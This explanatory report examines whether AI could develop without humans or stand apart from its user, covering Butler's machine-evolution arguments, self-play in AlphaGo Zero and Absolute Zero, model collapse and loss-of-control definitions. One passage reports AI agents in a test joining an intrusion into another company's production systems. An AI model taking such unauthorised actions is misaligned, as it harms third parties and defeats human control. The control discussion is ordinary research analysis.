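# AI that develops without humans, and AI as a tool separate from its user

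## What it means for AI to do without humans or to stand apart from its user

Independent development is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a population of such systems, could improve, maintain or multiply itself without human work or decisions. The decoupling view is the idea that an AI system is an external program, separate from its user, and that people should use and judge it as such. The first idea concerns AI's relationship with the people who build it, supply it and keep it running, while the second concerns its relationship with the person using it. Discussions of AI often treat the two as one idea because both present AI as independent.

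Neither claim implies the other. A pocket calculator is separate from its user by almost any standard, since it is a separate object and gives the same answer to anyone who presses the same keys. But it depends completely on people to design its circuit and change its battery, and it can't produce another calculator. The opposite combination is harder to find. Suppose a writer consults an AI system at every stage of every piece, until nobody can tell which ideas came from the writer and which from the AI, and the company behind the system has handed all its engineering to earlier versions, so that no human takes part in building the next one. That AI would develop without human engineers and would still be part of how its user thinks.

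Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. Designing its successor does not make an AI system separate from its users. When a court treats a chatbot as a separate product, it does not settle whether the chatbot could do without engineers.

### Models, systems, tools and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output, such as a reply. Today's leading models learn how to do this from examples rather than from rules written out by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in stages. A typical model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, developers run examples through the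 network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, to improve the result. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. The finished weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer and runs it.

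People use AI through a system, meaning one or more models plus the software around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other applications. The distinction matters to whether an AI is separate from its user, because two people can use the same model through systems that do very different things.

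A tool, in the sense that matters for the arguments ahead, is a system that answers or computes on request and takes no further action by itself. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with an overseas vacation: an agent with that goal would break it into parts, make a plan and carry the plan out. A tool would return a suggested itinerary and stop. (Engineers also use "tool" for a piece of software that an agent can call, such as a web browser, which is a different sense.)

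The line between the two is blurry. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an AI agent and drew four properties from them: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having a causal effect on an environment), goal complexity, and generality. Each is a matter of degree, so a system can be more agentic in one respect than in another.

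### Five kinds of dependence

The question of whether AI could do without people is too broad unless we specify which human role it would do without. There are at least five such roles.

| Kind of dependence | What people supply | Example | What doing without it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The ideas and engineering behind a new system | A researcher works out a better way to arrange a network's layers | AI systems invent, build and test the change |
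| Data | The material from which a model learns | Radiologists label a set of scans | The model learns from material that people did not make |
| Upkeep | Power, hardware and repair | A technician replaces a failed chip | Machines run the power stations and the chip factories |
| Purposes | The goals that a system pursues | A traveller asks for a holiday within a budget | The system sets its own final goals |
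| Selection | Decisions about which systems to keep and copy | A company withdraws one model and gives its computers to another | Systems spread without anyone choosing them |

Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, is a convenient worked example because Anthropic publishes long reports, called system cards, on the models behind it.

Human designers still matter for Claude, though less than they did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card for the Claude Fable 5 model on "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic took that ability seriously enough to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as help with chip design. But accelerating work only shortens it, so the phrase is evidence that AI needs fewer hours from human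 designers, not that it can do without them.

Anthropic says that it trains its models on public material from the internet, on datasets both public and private, and on synthetic data, meaning material that other models produced. People wrote much of the internet text. Synthetic data also depends on people indirectly if the models that generated it learned from human writing. Depending on existing writing is different from depending on people to keep writing. If everybody stopped writing tomorrow, a new model could still learn from the old text, but it would learn nothing about what people did afterwards.

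AI needs upkeep whichever sense of independence is meant. Claude runs in data centres that use electricity and wear out. Copies of one model may share weights and computers, so a single fault can affect many of them at once. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that people do much of the repair after such failures.

A model's purposes come from the user, whose message sets the task, and from Anthropic, which shaped the response by deciding in training which outputs to reward. Agents complicate this because they set many intermediate goals themselves. The definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected disagree about whose goals an agent serves. In one from 1999, agents "meet their design objectives", while in one from 1997, an agent pursues "its own agenda". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds for present systems. An agent planning a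 holiday may decide by itself to compare hotel prices before flights, but it is choosing a subgoal of a task that someone else set. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their highest grade of goal complexity for agents that can generate their own goal structures without limit.

Of the ways AI depends on humans, selection is the easiest for outsiders to observe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was released generally, with extra restrictions on some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. People decided who would get which form. Customers also influence selection, because a model that nobody pays for is unlikely to keep its share of computing power.

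The chatbot therefore needs people for all five, though least for design and data. But people can take part without contributing much. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A manager who approves a release based on tests that only another AI system can follow has formally made a decision, but the decision may have depended little on the manager.

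### Three questions about separateness

Someone who calls an AI system separate from its user may mean any of three things: that the system can run and act without the user, that it is not part of the user's thinking, or that the law does not attribute its output to the user. A system can be separate in one of these senses but not in another.

AI systems can run and act without the user to varying degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these degrees with a six-level scale adapted from self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or group who directs it. At the middle levels, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At the highest level, it performs every task without oversight, which they consider undesirable unless the system's abilities are strictly limited. They also contrast an AI financial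 adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first affects the market only if a person acts on its advice.

A model's place on that scale depends heavily on the system it runs in. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains that a system's configuration determines its autonomy, while its software tools determine which actions it can take. ChatGPT can read a user's files on Google Drive only if the user switches on a suitable tool and, for some tools, provides login details. Coding agents such as Claude Code can work through several steps from one instruction. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular system, with particular permissions, can act without its user than to ask this about a model alone.

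A system's permissions do not determine whether it forms part of the user's thinking, which is a question about minds. People constantly pass mental work to things outside their heads. Bengio and colleagues call this cognitive offloading, and it can happen even when the thing is completely separate from the person, as when a driver relies on a navigation app for the route. The extended mind thesis in philosophy goes further and holds that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. Neither a calculator in a drawer nor a notebook that its owner consults all day can act alone, but only the notebook could plausibly play such a role.

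When an AI system's output contains a promise or causes a loss, the legal issue is whose act it counts as. The candidates include the user, the business that deployed the system and the developer. Physical separateness does not settle the issue, since an attorney is a different person from the client and can still act on the client's behalf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest agency law, which covers such relationships, as a useful framework for AI, and they count liability for what AI agents do among the problems that governance needs to address. In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, with authority and duties that come with the role. In computing, a program that books flights is an agent whether or not any court would call it one. Below, "agent" has the computing sense unless the context is plainly legal.

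### Two senses of "decoupling"

The decoupling view has no founding text or school, so each argument for it is its author's own. The word "decoupling" also has a quite different use. People currently decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate, and Lo and Zhao, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, write, "We call the end of this control decoupling."

Lo and Zhao use "replication" for the fairly ordinary ways that AI systems multiply, as when companies deploy more copies or developers train a new model on the outputs of an old one. As long as people control this, a system spreads because someone wanted more of it. Without that control, systems whose behaviour led to more copies would become more common, even if no system intended to reproduce. To keep the two uses apart, this report uses "the decoupling view" only for the view about AI and its user, and calls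 Lo and Zhao's event "the end of human control over replication".

A person could accept the decoupling view about every chatbot on sale and still think the event will never happen. The event is also narrower than independent development, because it removes people's direct control over selection but leaves the other four dependences in place. In Lo and Zhao's population model, people can keep repairing AI systems after losing control of which ones multiply.

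### Why the answers matter

When an AI system depends on people, they can withhold what it needs. Technicians can stop repairing it, and a company can refuse to copy it. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. They describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If AI needed nobody, several of the obvious paths would be gone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks to assess and mitigate.

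Control can also fail in part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose a lower level without losing the higher ones. An engineer who cannot predict an agent's next step may still be able to cut its power. People might also have a power switch and not use it, so an AI's dependence on people is a safeguard only while they are able and willing to use it. Bengio and colleagues call one version of this problem passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves.

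Whether an AI is separate from its user affects who is responsible for what it does. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did far more than answer a question as a tool would, but they ran on computers that people supplied, in a test that people set up. Their ability to act without step-by-step direction does not determine who should pay for the harm. If the user is not held responsible because the system is separate, either the developer or the business that deployed it must take responsibility, or the victim bears the loss.

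## Samuel Butler's two arguments about machines

The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) argued about both ideas in the 1860s. He was living in New Zealand, where he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about mechanisation and evolution. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, published his pseudonymous letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a new kingdom of life that would one day rule over people. Two years later, in *Lucubratio Ebria*, he answered the letter as if somebody else had written it. He now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as beings in their own right, because they were additions to the human body.

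Butler attributed the two arguments to different fictional writers in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed much of its machinery. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy the machines, then summarises the only serious reply.

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the treatise's theory "obviously absurd" and said he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurd claim plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a work of theology. He took the reply more seriously. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that it had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still thought sound. His disbelief doesn't refute the treatise, but nearly every step in it is an analogy that needs checking.

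### The evolution argument

The argument begins with the claim that new machines are modified descendants of old ones, as the pocket watch is of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Some machines keep useless remnants of earlier forms. One Erewhonian is delighted by the small knob under the bowl of the traveller's pipe, which he thinks is what remains of a base that once kept the hot bowl off the table.

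People then keep and copy the better versions. In the 1863 letter, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. The treatise adds that machines can't struggle against one another as animals do, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to adopt good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind. So although selection depends on people, no single person is free to stop it.

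In *The Book of the Machines*, where the treatise begins, the writer next considers speed. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and points out how far machines have come in the last thousand. He is alarmed by the rate of change, which he doesn't expect human abilities to match, but he fears no existing machine.

The author also sees no fixed limit to what machines could become. Someone looking at the hot, lifeless early earth would have denied that consciousness could ever arise there, but it did. Machines had also begun to do things that once required an animal. A plough gets its energy from food in the stomach of a man or a horse, while a steam engine burns its own coal and regulates its own speed. He concludes that machines may surpass people given enough time, and that people should destroy the most advanced ones while they still can.

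The final step is weak because a lack of proof that a limit exists isn't evidence that there is none. The step about speed has a less obvious problem. Machines changed faster than animals because people were designing them. If every engineer had stopped work in 1872, steam engines would have stopped developing while animals went on evolving. The speed that frightens the treatise's author therefore partly reflects how much machines depended on human design.

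### Whether machines can reproduce

Critics of the theory objected that machines do not breed. The chapter *The Machines* answers with the example of red clover, which can't reproduce unless a bumblebee fertilises it. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

A critic might add that machines don't reproduce their own kind, since the machine that makes a thimble was not made by a thimble. But a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and then a butterfly. The author also thinks it misleading to regard a steam engine as one thing, because it is more like a city. Specialised machines make each of its parts, and assembly is done separately.

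The clover example answers the objection, because an organism that needs help to reproduce still reproduces. But it doesn't show that machines are independent. Clover would die out without its bees, and Butler conceded in 1863 that machines depended entirely on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs of their own. An engineer also contributes more than a bee does, because the engineer decides what the next engine will be like, while the bee is only collecting food.

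A harder objection is that human selection keeps machines subordinate, because a machine that stops being useful goes extinct. The treatise's author answers that people can no longer do without machines. If they lost every tool, all their clothing and all knowledge of mechanics, he says, they would be extinct in six weeks. This may show that people can't give up machinery as a whole, but not that they can't reject a particular machine, which is what selection requires. A city that couldn't survive without electricity, for example, can still close one of its power stations.

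### The limb argument

The reply, in the concluding chapter of *The Machines*, is that humans are evolving, rather than machines. It describes man as a "machinate mammal", an animal that makes extra limbs and leaves them lying about the world. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The pocketbook example anticipates the modern argument that tools can extend the mind. Chance shaped other animals' limbs over millions of years, whereas people add theirs deliberately. On this account machines can't overtake people, because they are people's limbs and improving them makes people better equipped.

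This is nearly the opposite of the decoupling view, since it denies that the machine is separate from its user. Butler draws out an awkward consequence for laughs. If machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor, and a man who can hire a special train is a more highly organised creature than one who can only walk. The joke also qualifies the claim that mechanical progress is human progress, because the progress goes first to whoever can pay for the machine. The reply's author also worries that machines will make life so easy that the human body withers into a useless remnant.

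The two arguments share the premises that machines improve through human use and that people have come to rely on them. They differ on where the person stops and the machine starts. One way to decide is to ask who controls the machine. A spade does nothing until somebody pushes it, so calling it part of the digger is at least reasonable. A train is a worse example than Butler's spokesman thinks. The passenger chooses whether to board, but other people choose the route and the stops, so if the train is the passenger's limb, other people mostly control it.

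The Erewhonians preferred the treatise. After a long argument over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, they settled on a cut-off of 271 years. They destroyed everything invented since then, and civil wars followed.

### Would machines be kind to the people they need?

Butler ends his 1863 letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, but he also offers a consolation. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would probably treat people kindly, because the machines' existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". They would need people to feed and repair them, help produce their young and dispose of their dead.

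One of the conjecture's two premises is that machines will continue to depend on people. Butler is inconsistent about this within a single paragraph. He writes that the production of new machines will always remain in human hands, then grants that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people want them to. The second statement fits the rest of his argument better. A machine that needs fewer attendants is cheaper to run, so its owners have a reason to prefer it, and Butler's examples include engines that supply themselves with oil. Ordinary human selection can therefore reduce machines' need for people without any machine seeking independence.

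By 1872 Butler had weakened the conjecture. In *Erewhon* he gives it to complacent people whom the treatise's author despises, and they say only that machines will depend on humans "in a great measure". They see no cause for anxiety so long as people remain profitable to the machines. The history of the horse shows why that condition matters. People looked after many horses while they needed them for transport, and far fewer once engines did the work.

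The other premise is that depending on others gives one a reason to treat them kindly. Farm animals are poor evidence for it. A farmer who depends on sheep has a reason to keep the flock alive and breeding, but also slaughters sheep. Butler asserts without support that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. He notes that machines couldn't eat people, but needing somebody's labour is a reason to keep that person working, which can fall well short of kindness. The complacent Erewhonians say that slaves are tolerably happy if they have good masters, but this assumes that the machines would be good masters, which the conjecture was meant to establish.

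What machines need as a group can also differ from what benefits any one of them. Even if all machines need human repairers, a machine that does nothing for people could still be repaired along with the rest, without the effort of being useful. A machine benefits from treating people well only if people give more help to machines that do so. Lo and Zhao, who open their paper with Butler's conjecture, test this condition formally.

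### What changes when the machine is software

A steam engine can't read or revise its own blueprint, but a program might be able to. This possibility is central to Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that artificial organisms, at first designed by people, would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. In the early stage, people would modify the programs for commercial purposes, and both people and programs would benefit. Farmer and Belin call this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. Later, the programs could take control of their own blueprints and become self-modifying tools. Butler had not made clear how machines would stop needing human designers, and Farmer and Belin described a specific way it could happen.

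Farmer and Belin also identified the fragility of conventional programs as an obstacle, since a random change to the code almost always does damage. Computer viruses copied themselves, but they evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. Evolution without humans still required programs that could learn from experience and programs that could write other programs.

Neural networks have removed much of the first difficulty. A small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only a little, which is why training can improve a network through many small adjustments. Copying the weights passes on everything the network has learned. Butler's first step, that machines vary and pass on their variations, is therefore more literally true of an AI model than of a steam engine.

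Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, describes an early attempt at selection without a human breeder. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Barricelli used a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to create a world of 512 cells, each holding a number or nothing. He filled it with random numbers, drawn by shuffling playing cards, and set rules that let a number copy itself only when certain other numbers were present. Groups of numbers that reproduced together soon appeared. Some could repair themselves after he deleted digits, and others were parasites. But within a few hundred generations a single variety would take over the world and evolution would stop, until Barricelli used different rules in different regions.

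No one chose which candidates survived in Barricelli's simulation, so selection inside a computer doesn't require a person to judge each one. People still supplied the machine and the rules, and intervened when the process stalled. His later programs, which evolved to play a simple board game, briefly reached the level of a human beginner in 1963 but got no further.

Dyson also answers the complaint that software can't be evolving because people write it and copy it. He argues that software corresponds to DNA rather than to a whole organism, and DNA also needs a cell to copy it. Like the clover argument, this explains how something can replicate while depending on a host, but it doesn't answer the objection that people design software. Dyson's own examples of successful code include OS/360, an IBM operating system that took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug, and no cell does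 anything comparable for its DNA. In his review of Dyson's book, the philosopher Peter Suber found its broader thesis, that a collective intelligence is emerging from people and machines together, fascinating but lacking in detailed support.

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee addresses the problem of the designers in a 2017 essay accompanying his book *Plato and the Nerd*. He thinks people overestimate how much of a program is planned. Programmers mostly recombine existing code, in languages that have outlived their competitors. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote in 1908 that Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats, and that bad designs were not copied because the boats sank. He calls the equivalent process in software "facilitated evolution", in which engineers resemble animal breeders more than inventors. Lee advises nurturing the mutual dependence between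 people and software, which he thinks makes symbiosis more likely than annihilation. Wikipedia, for instance, helps its readers, who maintain and improve it.

Lee makes a good case that no one designs a large system from scratch. But a breeder still chooses which animals to mate, so Lee's account reduces the human role in design while leaving selection largely to people. He also advises people to preserve a dependence that Butler tended to take for granted, which turns Butler's prediction into a policy. This advice has the same problem as the second premise, because programs survive by attracting attention and earning money for somebody, and a program can do both without being good for its users.

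Programs are easy to copy, so the objection about reproduction doesn't apply to them, but it still applies to the hardware. Every running copy needs chips and electricity, and chips are made in something very like Butler's city of specialised machines, with people working throughout it. As with steam engines, fast improvement is evidence of independence only if the machines are doing the designing.

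The limb argument is somewhat weaker for software. It suits a program that works like a spade, such as a calculator or a spelling checker, but suits an agent less well because an agent chooses many of its own steps. A chatbot that millions of people share, and that its developer can alter overnight, is more like the train.

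## Learning without human examples

Samuel Butler's steam engines needed people to design and repair them, but unlike AI models, they didn't have to learn anything. Much of what language models learn from is human writing, so whether AI could develop without people depends partly on whether a model can learn from material it generates itself. Models can do this in board games. The results with language are more mixed, and depend largely on whether something outside the model can check its answers.

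### Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. The next year its developer, Google's AI company DeepMind, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and improved by playing against itself.

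AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Its input is a board position, and its outputs are a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Both outputs are worthless at first. Training improves them in a loop:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It simulates 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that did well in earlier simulations and moves it has rarely tried. At the end of each line the network estimates who is winning, and the program passes that estimate back to the moves that led there.
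2. The program picks a move according to how often the search visited each one. It does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

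The algorithm in step 4 tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the network's own. The last term stops the weights, θ, from growing too large. If the network estimated 0.2 for a position and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, it would be 0.01.

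The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. After 40 days of training, the network without search had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search, the program's rating was 5,185. The network learns to pick those better moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero's training also selected networks automatically. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. As in Nils Barricelli's 1953 simulation, no person judged the candidates.

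To see whether human games would have helped, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games. Its program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each. It dropped the contests between old and new networks and kept updating a single one. The two programs' main matches, each of 100 games, went as follows.

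| Program | Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days and 4.9 million games | Go | AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days and 29 million games | Go | AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero | Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
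| AlphaZero | Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero | Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

Self-play removed the dependence on human data, but people remained in charge of the system's design, upkeep and purpose. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero: the legal moves, how a game ends, a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They also borrowed the network's architecture from image recognition and tuned the search using a preliminary run. They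 made winning the program's aim by scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If they had swapped the two numbers, the same training loop would have produced a program skilled at losing.

### A language model that sets its own problems

Few uses of language have rules that settle who was right, as the rules of Go settle who won. Computer code is a partial exception, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Developers already use automatic checks in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if the check finds its final answer correct. People usually write or select the problems.

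In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model alternates between proposing problems and solving them, and a Python interpreter checks both the problems and the answers.

Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For instance, the program might reverse a word, with "stop" as the input and "pots" as the output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest, in one of three ways:

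- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on examples the model hasn't seen.

To create a deduction or abduction problem, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output. Python rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different answers when run twice. The answer key is therefore reliable even when the model makes a mistake. If it writes a program that deletes vowels instead of one that reverses words, the recorded output is still what that program produces.

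The model is also rewarded for proposing useful problems. It attempts each proposed problem several times, and the reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, while one solved in six earns 0.25. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard but still possible, and they get harder as it improves.

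The main test used a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model with 7 billion weights. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice problems were about code.

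The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and the results suggest that this mattered a lot. A coding model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2, so the method helped more when the model was already more capable. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the average rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, while a method that used human-selected problems raised the same model's average to 20.5.

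AlphaGo Zero could start without human examples because even random legal moves eventually finish a game, and a finished game has a winner. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, almost none of which would run as a program, so it would have hardly any problems to learn from. Absolute Zero is good evidence that a model already trained on human examples can keep improving without new ones in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but it isn't evidence that the model could have reached that starting point without human examples.

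### When models learn from their own output

No tool can check most writing the way Python can check code. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when models learn from unchecked generated text. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the next generation trained on the continuations instead of the originals. They repeated this over several generations.

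They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. It rose again in later generations trained only on generated text, but the rise was slight when each generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

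Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. The model loses rare cases early on, and later its output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

A small example shows why rare cases go first. Suppose one text in a collection of 1,000 is about a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly, so each text it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the disease. It writes 1,000 texts, and the next model learns from those alone. The chance that none is about the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the disease does appear, it runs a similar risk in every later generation. The chance that it has vanished is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

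Averages can hide this loss. If we ran the experiment many times, the average number of texts about the disease would stay at one in every generation. But after ten generations, the runs where the disease survived would have about six such texts each, and the rest would have none.

Now suppose every model learns from the original 1,000 texts plus everything earlier models wrote. Even if no model ever writes about the disease, it still makes up 1 text in 11,000 after ten generations, so the next model can still learn about it. *Model non-collapse* (2025) reaches a related result for simple distributions like this one, where models avoid collapse as long as each batch keeps a reasonable chance of including a real sample.

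Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements by training a series of small language models on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models made larger errors on test stories over time. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the errors stayed level or fell. Models trained on an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the collection explains only part of the difference.

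They also explain the difference with a simple mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight line to the previous generation's noisy output. If new data replace old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit, like 1 + 1 + 1 + .... If the data accumulate, the additions shrink, like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. If the collection grows but is purely synthetic, the additions shrink more slowly, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., and the total still grows without limit, though very slowly.

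Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the "original" children's stories, so the unchanging reference set that protected the later models didn't have to come directly from people. But models that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they define model collapse differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows without limit. In an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, they noted that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The model was clearly worse but still useful. The most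 alarming experiments assume that developers delete all their real data, which Schaeffer and colleagues argue is unlikely. They agree, however, that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Some of them had worked on the accumulation study, so their paper isn't an independent assessment of it.

Theoretical work hasn't settled the matter either. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples where those assumptions fail and models collapse very quickly. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, and because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

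To develop independently, models have to improve as well as avoid collapse. AlphaGo Zero's data improved with each round because the search found better moves than the network and the rules decided who had won. A language model that simply writes more text has neither advantage, but checking the text can supply one of them. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have found that models learn much more from synthetic data when errors are filtered out first, and in some settings the filtered data worked better than the full human-written set.

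Models are often poor at checking their own work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that when models revise their own text, the improvements tend to stop within a few rounds. Models often fail to fix a mistake even when told exactly where it is. If a model gets a fact wrong when it writes an answer, it is likely to make the same error when it checks the answer.

### The case for learning from experience

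Real-world results could also serve as the check on what an AI does. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will soon learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method it used.

They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Imitation also can't supply discoveries nobody has made yet, and human judges hold a model back if they don't recognise a good idea. An agent's own experience doesn't have these limits, because a stronger agent can try harder things and so generates more useful data. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs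 based on human work, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this beyond mathematics. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and might develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought. Above all, their rewards would come from measurable results. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from the measured strength of a new material.

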